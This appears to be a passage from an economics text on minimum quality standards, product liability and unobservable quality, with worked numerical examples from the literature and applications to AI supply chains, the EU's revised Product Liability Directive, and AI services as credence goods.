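*Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) assumes that better products cost more per unit to make, so a minimum standard need not lower hedonic prices. Suppose tastes run from 3 to 4, everybody buys, and a unit of quality q costs q²/2. The firms choose qualities of 2.75 and 4.25. A minimum standard of 3 leads the higher-quality firm to choose 4.33, and the cheaper product's price per unit of quality rises from 1.65 to 1.75. Buyers still gain, because the quality gap has narrowed and they value the improvement at more than the price increase.

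The gain can disappear if the quality gap between the firms widens. In this kind of market, the top firm raises its quality by more than the floor raises its rival's if marginal unit cost rises less than half as steeply at the top quality as it does on average between the two qualities. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, explain that the low-quality firm then profits, but its gain is smaller than the losses of the top firm and of buyers who care little about quality. They add that a moderate floor raises total surplus for many cost functions when firms compete on price, so unit costs alone don't reverse Ronnen's result.

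Napel and Oldehaver also report that if buyers get some benefit from a product regardless of its quality, as in Kuhn's work, a minimum quality standard raises welfare only if that benefit is small compared with the benefit that depends on quality.

Quantity competition is the change that most clearly reverses the welfare result. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept Ronnen's development costs but had firms compete in quantities instead of prices. A mildly restrictive floor then always lowers total welfare. Because such firms separate their products less, a floor has less to correct. In the running example, where the cheaper product already has a quality of 0.090, a floor of 0.10 has these effects:

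| | No floor | Floor of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Better product's quality | 0.2519 | 0.2524 |
| Price per unit of quality, better product | 0.451 | 0.445 |
| Price per unit of quality, worse product | 0.275 | 0.277 |
| Share who buy | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.0402 | 0.0412 |
| Profit of both firms | 0.0222 | 0.0208 |
| Welfare | 0.0624 | 0.0620 |

Buyers as a group still gain, but the gain goes to those who care most about quality. Those who stay with the cheaper product pay more per unit of quality, and a few people stop buying. Both firms lose, and together they lose more than buyers gain. These effects are small, and Napel and Oldehaver show that an effect on collusion may outweigh them. If firms that compete in quantities would otherwise collude, a minimum standard makes collusion harder to sustain, because it raises costs and makes the top firm more inclined to abandon the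 agreement. They report that Häckner found the opposite for firms that compete on price and have development costs, namely that more similar products make collusion easier.

A third firm changes the top firm's response. In the running example with price competition, three firms would choose qualities of about 0.2527, 0.0497 and 0.0095 without a floor. A floor of 0.012 raises the lowest, and the middle firm moves up to 0.0503, but the top firm falls to 0.2525. Because the middle firm now has a closer rival below it, it raises its price less when the top firm moves away, so moving away earns the top firm less. More people buy, but the average quality of what they buy falls very slightly. Scarpa (1998) analysed such a market and, according to Garella, found that consumers gain overall while every firm's profit falls. Pezzino (2010), in *Minimum Quality Standards with More Than Two Firms Under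 Cournot Competition*, finds that a floor raises average quality if the three firms compete in quantities. In an earlier version of the paper, Pezzino also finds that welfare falls in this case if all the firms are domestic.

Garella finds a much larger reduction in the best product's quality, with only two firms. All his buyers value quality equally, but they differ in which brand's style they prefer, and one firm can improve its product more cheaply. Each firm's reward for an improvement is then proportional to the number of customers who will pay for it. When the floor raises the weaker product's quality, the stronger firm loses customers and has less reason to invest. With one set of values that fits his assumptions (a style parameter of 0.25 and a rival whose development costs are twice as high), the firms choose qualities of 0.56 and 0.06. A floor of 0.1 lowers the better product's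 quality to 0.52, and the average quality sold falls from 0.47 to 0.43. People who had bought the better product are worse off.

Ronnen's result that the leader improves its product therefore depends on the assumptions that buyers differ only in how much they value quality and that there are only two firms.

### A monopolist's cheap versions

A quality floor can raise welfare even with a single seller, when there is no price competition to sharpen. The monopolist that sells bicycle lights to Fay and Gus makes Fay's light poor so that Gus won't buy it, and a floor can stop the firm from making it so poor. If the law requires a quality of at least 1.5, Fay's light improves from 1 to 1.5, Gus's price drops from $8 to $7.50, and welfare per pair of buyers rises from $6 to about $6.38.

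The firm can also respond by dropping the cheap light. Suppose there are three buyers like Gus for every two like Fay, so that without a floor the cheap light has a quality of only 0.5. A floor of 1.2 is still well below the 2 that would be best for Fay, but it makes selling only to buyers like Gus more profitable than selling to both types. Fay then has no light, and Gus pays $9 instead of $8.50. For this reason, Besanko and colleagues conclude that a quality floor on a monopolist's product line can raise or lower welfare.

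They find that a slight price ceiling is more reliable. Suppose there are again equal numbers of each buyer, and the price of any light is capped at $7. Gus's light was selling for $8, so the firm cuts its quality from 3 to 2.7 to save cost. To keep Gus from buying the cheap light, the firm now adds value by improving his light instead of lowering its price. Because his light is below its best quality, each extra dollar of value costs the firm less than a dollar. Improving Fay's cheap light therefore costs the firm less than before, and its quality rises from 1 to 1.1. Welfare rises from $6 to $6.05. No lower cap does better, and at $6 the gain is gone. In this example, the ceiling offers a small benefit at low risk, while the floor offers a larger one if the regulator knows enough about the buyers not to set it too high.

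### Child-care standards

In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, Hotz and Xiao (2011) measured the effects of American states' child-care standards by following local markets and individual centres over time. They controlled for fixed differences between states, for changes common to all states and, where the data allowed, for fixed differences between centres, so their estimates depend on what happened when a state changed its rules. Simply comparing strict and lenient states would be misleading, because states that choose strict rules may already differ in income or in the demand for good care.

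Regulation reduced the number of child care centres, especially in lower-income markets, and raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income areas. This pattern is hard to reconcile with Ronnen's prediction that a minimum standard leaves every buyer better off. It looks more like the cases in which a firm leaves the market or drops its cheap version. One likely reason is that quality in child care depends heavily on staff, so it adds to the cost of each place, and poorer parents may be unwilling or unable to pay for it. Lower-income families had fewer centres to choose from, though the number of children with places may not have fallen, since the remaining centres could have grown.

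### A floor on one layer of the AI supply chain

In all these models, each firm sets the quality of its own product. But an AI product often passes through two firms, one that develops a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a use such as health care or legal work. Lawmakers have to decide which of them to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) notes that Colorado's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 1047 and the EU AI Act all distinguish between the two.

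Laufer and colleagues model a developer that moves first and a specialist that builds on its work. Each chooses how much to invest in performance and in safety, and they share revenue that increases with both. The first version of their paper also has a simpler game in which only safety counts. Suppose the developer brings safety to s₀, the specialist raises it to s₁, and they split revenue of s₁ equally. The developer's profit is s₁/2 − s₀², and the specialist's is s₁/2 − (s₁ − s₀)². Each adds safety until the next unit costs as much as its half of the extra revenue, so each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5.

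Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety of 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the market already delivers. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever it starts with. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist does all the work, because its half of the revenue still exceeds its cost. The developer earns 0.2 this way, compared with 0.1875 before, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.4. The same happens for any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would earn less than 0.1875 from a barely compliant product, so it keeps investing.

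| Rule | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.4 on the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Floors of 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strong floor on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the surplus. A floor on the developer alone also raises safety, at the developer's expense. With floors on both, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would without regulation. Each firm counts only half of the revenue that its own investment brings in, so both would have liked to agree in advance to invest more. Neither could have trusted the other to keep that agreement,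 but the law makes it binding. Floors cannot raise safety above 2, because beyond that no division of the work covers both firms' costs and they abandon the product.

Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in performance and safety without regulation, there is always a weak safety floor on the specialist that backfires. In their simulations, the effect persisted when the firms bargained over how to split the revenue. They also prove that a floor at or above the level of safety the market already reaches cannot backfire. The practical risk is therefore a downstream rule that requires slightly less safety than firms already provide, which is the kind they are least likely to resist.

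The proof covers a wide range of costs, but only for a market with one developer and one specialist in which customers pay more for a safer product. The firms therefore have a reason to invest in safety without any law. If they had none, there would be no voluntary investment for a weak floor to reduce. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, a floor never backfires.

In the model, the two firms' investments are also interchangeable, so a specialist can make up for whatever the developer left out. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can instead weaken the safety its developer built in, especially when the weights are public. If a specialist can't replace some of the developer's safety work, a product that meets the downstream floor without that work may be less safe than one with the same score whose developer did it.

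## What if buyers misjudge the risk, and can liability correct it?

Liability makes a firm pay for harm its product has caused, whereas a minimum quality standard applies before the product goes on sale. Under strict liability the firm pays for all the harm, and under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Whether either rule makes products safer depends largely on what buyers know about the risk.

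### When buyers know the risk

Suppose buyers' values for a product, leaving accidents aside, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With proper care, a unit costs 0.2 to make and causes its buyer an expected harm of 0.2. It is efficient to sell to everyone who values the product at more than 0.4, so the efficient output is 0.6.

If competing firms are strictly liable, they charge 0.4 to cover production and compensation. Buyers ignore the danger because they expect compensation, and 60% of them buy. Without liability, the firms charge 0.2, but buyers who know the risk are willing to pay 0.2 less, so again 60% buy. A monopolist sells to 30% of buyers in either case, charging 0.7 with liability and 0.5 without.

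The liability rule doesn't affect care either. Suppose a safety feature costs 0.1 per unit and prevents 0.11 of harm. A liable firm installs it to save 0.11 in compensation, and a firm with no liability installs it because buyers will pay 0.11 more.

Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, show that in the traditional model a firm chooses the level of care that minimizes unit cost plus expected harm, regardless of the liability rule or the number of rivals. They relate this result to Spence's analysis of quality. Each unit exposes every buyer to the same expected harm, so the marginal buyer values safety as much as the average buyer does.

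If liability changes nothing, the money spent on lawsuits is wasted. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) concludes that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, partly because market forces often give firms a reason to improve safety even without it. Daughety and Reinganum caution that this argument depends on buyers observing how much care a firm takes. If buyers can't observe this, a firm that faces no liability takes no care.

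The argument also relies on harm growing in proportion to use, which fails for contaminants that build up in the body. Suppose a person who consumes q units suffers an expected harm of 0.1q². At two units the total harm is 0.4, but harm is rising at a rate of 0.4 per unit. Without liability, the buyer will pay 0.4 less for each unit, so the firm loses 0.8 on the sale, twice the harm. It would rather be liable and pay 0.4. Daughety and Reinganum find that such a firm may deliberately violate a negligence standard when buyers can see the violation, because being liable strengthens demand. For a given output, the firm without liability also chooses too much safety, because it gains twice the value of each reduction in harm.

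### When buyers underestimate it

In 1977, Spence considered competing firms whose customers underestimate the risk. According to Daughety and Reinganum, he showed that strict liability with full compensation leads to the best safety and output if consumers are risk-neutral (they care only about their average loss). Buyers' errors then do no damage, because a buyer who expects full compensation doesn't need to judge the risk. If consumers are risk-averse, the best outcome can require the firm to pay the state as well as the victim after an accident.

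Market power changes this conclusion. Polinsky and Rogerson (*Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, 1982) point out that a firm with market power sells too little, while buyers who underestimate a risk buy too much if they have to bear it. A rule that leaves the harm with buyers can therefore offset some of the shortfall in sales.

Suppose buyers in the example perceive only half of the expected harm. Under negligence, firms take proper care and owe nothing, and buyers expect only 0.1 of harm. Competing firms charge 0.2 and sell 0.7, which is too much. A monopolist sells 0.35, which is too little but closer to the best level than the 0.3 it sells under strict liability. With no liability, firms drop the safety feature, because it costs 0.1 and buyers will pay only 0.055 more for it. The unit cost falls to 0.1, and the expected harm rises to 0.31.

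| Market | Liability rule | Price | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Strict liability | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| | Negligence | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| | None | 0.10 | 0.745 | 0.162 |
| Monopoly | Strict liability | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.135 |
| | Negligence | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.149 |
| | None | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.150 |

The ranking of liability rules under competition reverses under monopoly. Polinsky and Rogerson show that negligence is better than strict liability if market power is large enough, and that no liability may be better still if market power is even larger. But whether no liability is best depends on how much harm the missing care would have prevented. If the safety feature prevented 0.16 of harm instead of 0.11, the monopolist would still leave it out without liability, and welfare would fall to 0.130, below its level under strict liability.

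Negligence can do better even when the market is not close to a monopoly. If identical firms compete in quantities, as in the earlier comparison with price competition, negligence is better with fewer than 12 firms, and the two rules tie at 12. The offset is also limited, because the monopolist would sell only 0.4 even if buyers ignored the harm completely.

These results assume that courts set the standard of care at the efficient level and that every firm meets it. For this to happen, courts must know what proper care is and recognise when a firm falls short. If a court set the standard low enough for firms to omit the safety feature, negligence would have the same effect as no liability. The results also assume that buyers underestimate the harm. If buyers expected a harm of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the monopolist would sell 0.25 under negligence, less than under strict liability.

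### When some buyers face more risk than others

Even buyers who know the risk perfectly may have different reasons to care about it. Someone who uses a table saw every day has more accidents, and gets more out of the saw, than someone who uses it twice a year. In *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, Hua and Spier (2019) study a monopolist whose customers differ in this way. The monopolist can promise in the sales contract to compensate them for accidents.

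Suppose Jo will use a saw 10 times and Kim 30 times. The saw is worth $100 to each of them, plus $2 per use. A saw with an expected harm of e dollars per use costs 20/e dollars to make. They average 20 uses, so the planner chooses e to minimize 20/e + 20e, which gives $1 of expected harm per use.

Without liability, a monopolist that sells to both buyers sets its price at what Jo will pay, because she benefits less. She counts each dollar of harm per use as $10, so the firm minimizes 20/e + 10e and allows $1.41 of harm per use. This is Spence's result that a monopolist can provide too little quality because it caters to the marginal buyer, with safety as the quality.

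| Contract | Harm per use | Price | Profit per buyer | Kim's surplus | Welfare per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $1.41 | $105.86 | $91.72 | $11.72 | $97.57 |
| Full compensation | $1.00 | $120.00 | $80.00 | $40.00 | $100.00 |

If the firm offered full compensation, it would choose the right level of safety, because it would pay for the average buyer's accidents. But it earns more by not offering it, because compensation works like a discount that grows with use, and most of it goes to Kim, who would already pay more than the price.

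The firm has the opposite incentive if Jo and Kim both value the saw at $100 and use it equally, but Kim is three times as likely to get hurt. Kim is now the marginal buyer, so without compensation the firm makes the saw too safe for the average buyer. If the firm promises full compensation, it can charge both $100, its profit per buyer rises from about $51 to $60, and it chooses the efficient level of safety.

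Contracts can therefore correct too much safety but not too little. Hua and Spier find that the firm offers at least some compensation if the extra benefit from extra exposure is smaller than the expected harm at the efficient safety level. If the benefit is larger, the firm disclaims all liability and makes the product less safe than is efficient. The second case is probably the usual one when buyers differ in how often they choose to use a product, because people seldom choose a use that is worth less to them than its expected harm.

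The remedy is to require the firm to compensate buyers fully for harm, whatever the contract says. If everyone buys, this leads to the efficient level of safety, even when buyers can't see how safe the product is. It also corrects a problem that arises when the firm sells several versions. Without mandatory compensation, every version except the one for the highest-risk buyers is less safe than it should be, much as Mussa and Rosen's monopolist lowers quality for everyone except the customers who value it most.

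But when some people are priced out of the market, full compensation is too much. It raises the cost of serving heavy users, so the firm sells less when output is already too low. In one of Hua and Spier's simulations, where each accident does 0.5 of harm, the best mandatory payment is about 0.1. If safety is a quarter more expensive, the best payment is zero.

Competition may not solve the problem. Hua and Spier cite a 2014 paper by Choi and Spier in which competing firms offer too little compensation for accidents, because each hopes low payments will attract the customers who have the fewest accidents and leave the costly ones to its rivals. Products become less safe as a result.

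### More rivals, or closer ones

Market power has no effect on care in the traditional model, but it lowers care when a monopolist's marginal buyer is at less risk than the average one. Care also depends on whether firms pay for safety once, in the design, or on every unit. In Daughety and Reinganum's 2006 model, firms first pay to design a safer product and then decide how much to sell. The firms are strictly liable, but victims don't recover everything they lose, so safety still matters to buyers. Every firm makes its product less safe than it would if design cost nothing.

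Adding rivals makes each product less safe in this model. Total sales rise, but each firm sells less, so it has fewer units over which to recover the cost of a safer design. Firms with more market power therefore take more care, for the same reason that a larger market supports a better word processor.

Making the existing products closer substitutes lowers safety at first, because each firm's product is worth less to people who also buy the others. Once the products are already similar, making them more so raises safety, because a firm with a safer design can take more customers from its rivals. Taking those customers benefits the firm but not society, so firms can even overinvest in safety. Two firms never provide more safety than a planner who controls only safety and leaves output to the firms would choose, but a larger number of firms selling near-identical products can.

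*Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) adds reputation to the analysis, so a firm that cuts corners risks losing future sales. High compensation can make consumers careless, so the best policy is often partial liability combined with reputation. When products become less differentiated, prices fall and a good reputation earns the firm less, so more liability is needed to keep its product safe. Having more firms also makes a reputation less valuable, but each firm sells less and therefore saves less by cutting corners, as the working paper explains (Chen and Hua, 2015). The best level of liability can therefore rise or fall as firms enter.

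A court or regulator that wanted to adjust liability to competition would thus need to know how similar the firms' products are and whether safety is mainly a design cost, as well as the number of firms.

### Bystanders and firms that cannot pay

Buyers who know a product's risks make firms take account of harm to buyers, but not of harm to anyone else. Suppose all the harm in the first example falls on strangers, and that leaving out care lowers the unit cost from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises the harm from 0.2 to 0.6. Without liability, no buyer would pay extra for care, so firms would leave it out. Competing firms would charge 0.1 and sell 0.9 units, and welfare would be −0.135, which is worse than not having the product. A monopolist would sell 0.45 units, and welfare would be 0.034. Market power limits the damage here because it limits sales, but strict liability would do better. Welfare would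 then be 0.18 under competition and 0.135 under monopoly.

If buyers understood the risk and could pay damages, making them liable to bystanders would work as well as making firms liable, because buyers would then demand safer products. Hua and Spier cite a 2005 paper by Hay and Spier showing that producer liability is needed when buyers can't afford to compensate bystanders who are harmed.

The producer may also be unable to pay for the harm. Suppose that spending $5,000 on care lowers the chance of a $10 million accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. But a firm with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so care saves it only $1,000 and it doesn't take care. Under strict liability, a firm takes care only if it has more than $5 million. Under negligence, it needs only more than $2.5 million, because a careful firm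 owes nothing while a careless one can lose all its assets. Negligence therefore leads some firms to take care when strict liability would not, although victims of a careful firm's accident go uncompensated. If the possible harm is many times larger than any firm's assets, neither rule works well, and the case for rules that apply before an accident is stronger. This limit on what a firm can lose also matters in models of AI deployment.

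### How far product liability reaches AI models

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, extends strict product liability to software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive covers cloud services as well as installed programs, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable for it. A company cannot avoid this liability through its terms of service, because it owes compensation to the injured person whether or not that person is its customer. The directive therefore blocks the disclaimers that Hua and Spier's monopolist would choose, and can also protect bystanders.

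Strict liability is narrower here than in the models. A victim doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but does have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes a defective product as one that lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For AI, courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. If a chatbot is not defective but still hurts someone, the user bears the loss, as under negligence. Buyers who underestimate this risk buy more, so Polinsky and Rogerson's argument about output still applies to the harm that users bear.

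Proving a defect in a large AI model would be hard without the developer's records. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that a product was defective, for example when a company fails to disclose. The developer can rebut the presumption. A separate AI Liability Directive would have gone further on AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

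National governments have to write the revised directive into their own law, and many were slow. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 ten countries had published draft laws and only Hungary had adopted one. In early December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had still not published a draft. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification may bring them under the new ones. This could matter a good deal for AI models because developers update them often.

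Business customers get much less protection. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive doesn't cover purely economic losses or property used exclusively for work. A company that loses money because of an AI agent's mistake must rely on its contract, in which the developer may have disclaimed liability. American courts have also been reluctant to intervene between businesses. Hua and Spier cite a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court refused to apply product liability when a shipbuilder lost millions of dollars because of faulty turbines.

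The United Kingdom may follow the EU. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under strict liability. The consultation runs until January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish a final report late that year.

In the United States, courts have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in its conversations. This distinction is difficult to apply to a language model, because its developer influences what it will say through the same training and filters that make it safe. In September 2025, Senators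 Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law.

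## What happens when buyers cannot observe quality?

Buyers will pay something for a product that reduces a risk even if they underestimate that risk, but they will pay nothing extra for a safer product if they can't tell it from a more dangerous one. In that case, a firm's only rewards for care come from the law or from its reputation. How often buyers can't tell the difference depends on the kind of quality.

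Nelson (1970) distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only through use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after using the product. For example, a patient who has had his appendix out usually doesn't know whether he needed the operation.

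One product can have all three kinds of quality. A helmet's colour is a search quality, and its comfort on a long ride is an experience quality. Its protection in a crash is usually a credence quality, because most riders never crash and those who do can't compare the result with what a better helmet would have done.

### Why hidden quality earns nothing

In the monopolist's rule, v(x, q) is the amount by which the firm can raise its price when it improves quality. If buyers can't see quality, the price depends on the quality they expect, so v is zero however much they would value the improvement. The firm then makes the worst product it can get away with, and so would competing firms.

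Suppose the worst legal helmet has a quality of 2 and costs $1 to make. If Ann, Ben and Carl believe they are getting a quality of 10, the maker can sell them the poor helmet for $60 each and raise its profit from $105 to $177. But buyers who understand this expect a quality of 2, for which Carl will pay only $12. Profit is then $33, and buyers' surplus falls from $60 to $12. The maker would go back to making good helmets if it could prove their quality.

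The helmet maker chooses its quality, but in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), quality is already fixed and only the sellers know it. Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,500, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that, which are worth an average of $750 to them and $1,125 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,500. If the price drops to $1,125, owners withdraw the best of these cars, and the average car still on offer is worth about $844 to buyers. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of the price to buyers, so no cars are sold. If everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, selling all the cars would create an average gain of $500 per car.

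Hidden quality can destroy a market, but it doesn't always do so. If buyers valued each car at more than twice what its owner did, the average car on offer would be worth more to them than its price, and the market would survive.

### Reputation and the price premium

When buyers learn a product's quality only after buying it, they can punish a firm that cheats on quality by not coming back. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows that this threat works only if the firm earns a margin on each sale, since a firm that sells at cost loses nothing when its customers leave.

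Suppose a good unit costs c_H to make and a poor one c_L, the price is p, and the interest rate per period is r. Customers discover the quality after one period and tell everyone. An honest firm earns p − c_H now and in every later period. A cheat earns p − c_L once and then nothing. Honesty pays if

(p − c_H)(1 + r)/r ≥ p − c_L, which simplifies to p ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L).

If a good unit costs $10 to make, a poor one costs $6 and the interest rate is 10 percent, the price must be at least $10.40 to keep a seller from cheating. At that price, selling good units indefinitely and passing off one poor unit as good are both worth $4.40. At $10.20, honesty is worth $2.20 and cheating is worth $4.20.

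Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived this premium for markets with many sellers. A newcomer has no reputation, so it has to sell its first good unit for $6 and loses $4. Its later profits of $0.40 a period are worth $4, so entering the market brings no profit overall. The premium therefore requires market power only in the sense that firms can charge more than the cost of making another unit, and there can be many of them. A rival that charged $10.20 would attract no one, because buyers would know that it could gain by cheating.

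Buyers must know the firm's costs to work this out. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) considers buyers who are unsure which firms can make good products cheaply. An efficient firm can then show that it is efficient by spending conspicuously when it enters, for example on advertising. In the paper's example, it would spend $4.40 for each unit it can make per period, which is the most a cheat could earn before its customers left. In a more pessimistic outcome, buyers expect every newcomer to cheat, so no firm can earn a reputation and the expectation is never disproved.

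The premium also grows when cheating is hard to detect. Shapiro's 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives safety features as an example of attributes that buyers may not be able to judge after purchase. If customers discover the true quality with probability d in each period, the premium becomes (r/d)(c_H − c_L).

| Chance of discovery per period | Lowest price that keeps the firm honest |
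|---|---|
| Certain | $10.40 |
| 1 in 10 | $14 |
| 1 in 100 | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $410 |
| None | No price is high enough |

The last row shows a credence quality, which customers never notice. A firm that cheats on it never loses a customer, so a bigger margin gives the firm no reason to be honest. When the chance of discovery is 8 percent, a monopolist that can charge $15 would stay honest and a firm limited to $10.40 would not, but both would cheat if the chance were zero. Concentration can therefore support quality only if customers eventually notice it.

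A minimum standard lowers the price needed for reputation to deter cheating, because a seller who cheats must still meet the standard and so saves less. If the lowest-quality legal unit cost $8 to make instead of $6, the price needed with a 1-in-10 chance of discovery would fall from $14 to $12. Shapiro weighs this gain against the loss to people who wanted the cheapest version. To enforce the standard, the regulator must also be able to observe quality that buyers can't.

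More rivals can help if something else holds the price up. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, studies markets with fixed prices, such as health care for insured patients, in which buyers get a noisy signal of each seller's quality before they choose. A buyer facing one seller has to walk away sometimes, or the seller would cut quality. With more sellers, a cut is more likely to lose the sale to a rival, so buyers don't have to walk away as often. With enough sellers, quality rises too. But if the signals are too noisy, no trade occurs, however many sellers there are.

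### Signals, disclosure and certificates

Buyers can sometimes infer quality from price. Suppose a firm's product is either good, at a cost of $6 a unit, or poor, at $2, and only the firm knows which. At a price of p dollars, it sells 20 − p thousand units if buyers think the product is good and 12 − p thousand if they think it is poor. If buyers could see quality, the good firm would charge $13 and earn $49,000, and the poor firm would charge $7 and earn $25,000. When they can't, a poor firm could earn $77,000 by charging $13 if buyers believed its product was good. To signal its quality, the good firm has to charge about $18.48, a price at which the poor firm would earn no more by imitating it than the $25,000 it could earn at $7. High prices deter the poor firm more because it loses more profit on each lost sale. The good firm earns only about $19,000 at that price.

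In *Communicating quality*, Daughety and Reinganum also let the firm pay for a credible statement of its quality. In the example, the good firm would pay up to about $30,000 for one. The statement would be worth about $53,000 to the firm and its buyers together, because the price would be lower and more people would buy. If it costs $40,000, the firm signals through its price instead, although disclosure would be better overall. For this reason, Daughety and Reinganum find too little voluntary disclosure, whereas in earlier models, where quality didn't affect unit cost, there was typically too much.

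Price can't separate good firms from poor ones in this way if good units cost no more to make, because a poor firm then gains as much from charging the high price as a good firm does. Safety training for language models is largely a development cost, so buyers may learn little about it from the price of a subscription.

Firms can still disclose their quality, and if disclosure is free, buyers should in theory learn the quality of every firm. Take five firms with qualities from 1 to 5, and let buyers pay a silent firm for the average quality of all silent firms. If all are silent, the average is 3, so the best firm gains by disclosing. The average then falls to 2.5, so the next firm discloses too, and so on, until silence implies the lowest quality. If disclosure costs the equivalent of 0.75 units of quality, the process stops with the firms of quality 1 and 2 still silent. Daughety and Reinganum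 credit the argument to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. The argument requires that firms can't lie, buyers understand what firms disclose, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

When only some buyers can judge quality, better firms may gain more customers rather than charge higher prices. *Price Versus Quantity* (Metrick and Zeckhauser, 1999) found that among 982 American mutual funds, each extra percentage point of past annual return was associated with $4.55 million more in new money over three months, but not with higher sales charges. Among 60 car models from 1994, the better-rated ones sold more but did not have higher dealer markups. Both measures of quality are crude, and Metrick and Zeckhauser concede that past returns may be a poor guide to future ones. These results suggest that quality can be profitable if enough buyers recognise it, even when others can't.

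### When buyers see one quality and not another

Most products have some qualities that buyers see and some that they don't. Suppose a firm chooses a visible quality, a, and a hidden one, s, and every buyer would pay 1 for each unit of either quality they could see. If neither quality affects the other's cost, the firm drops s because buyers can't see it, and leaves a unchanged. The result changes if work on one quality makes the other cheaper, or makes it more expensive because, for example, both need the same engineers. The table assumes that buyers pay only for what they see. It uses a development cost of a²/2 + s²/2, spread over a population of size one, and adds as/2 when work on one quality makes the other more expensive or subtracts as/2 when it makes the other cheaper.

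| Effect of each quality on the other's cost | Both visible (a, s) | s hidden (a, s) |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 0.67, 0.67 | 1, 0 |
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Lowers it | 2, 2 | 1.33, 0.67 |

In the first row, hiding s raises visible quality by half, so a buyer comparing products would see progress even though the product is worth less overall. In the last row, buyers get some hidden quality as a by-product. How much an AI developer neglects hidden safety would therefore depend partly on whether safety work also makes the model more useful.

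### Two AI providers and users who cannot check

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI services whose answers users often can't verify. It is a preprint, posted in March 2026 without peer review. It measures quality as reliability for the user, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

Two providers each choose between an ordinary model and a more reliable one. Users differ in which provider they find more convenient. The reliable model has a fixed development cost, costs more per user and is slower. Its provider can buy truthful certification, such as an audit, which increases the share of users who understand that the model is better. The other users notice only that it is slower. The providers set prices last.

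Zhang and colleagues give formulas but no estimates, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose reliability is worth $3 to each user, the delay costs the user $0.20, serving the user costs an extra $0.30, and each provider's most loyal users would pay $1 to stay with it. A fifth of users understand reliability without certification, and the provider finds it worthwhile to raise this share to about 24 percent. A provider facing an ordinary rival would then develop the reliable model only if the fixed cost were below about $0.06 per user, although having one provider develop it would raise welfare at any fixed cost up to about $1.32. Between about $0.07 and $1.32, the only equilibrium without random choices is for both providers to sell the ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

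They attribute the trap to users' limited understanding. In this example, the trap would shrink but not disappear if nearly everyone understood. A provider would then pay only up to about $1.18 for a model worth developing at a cost of up to $2.12, because the rival would cut its price and limit what the better provider could charge.

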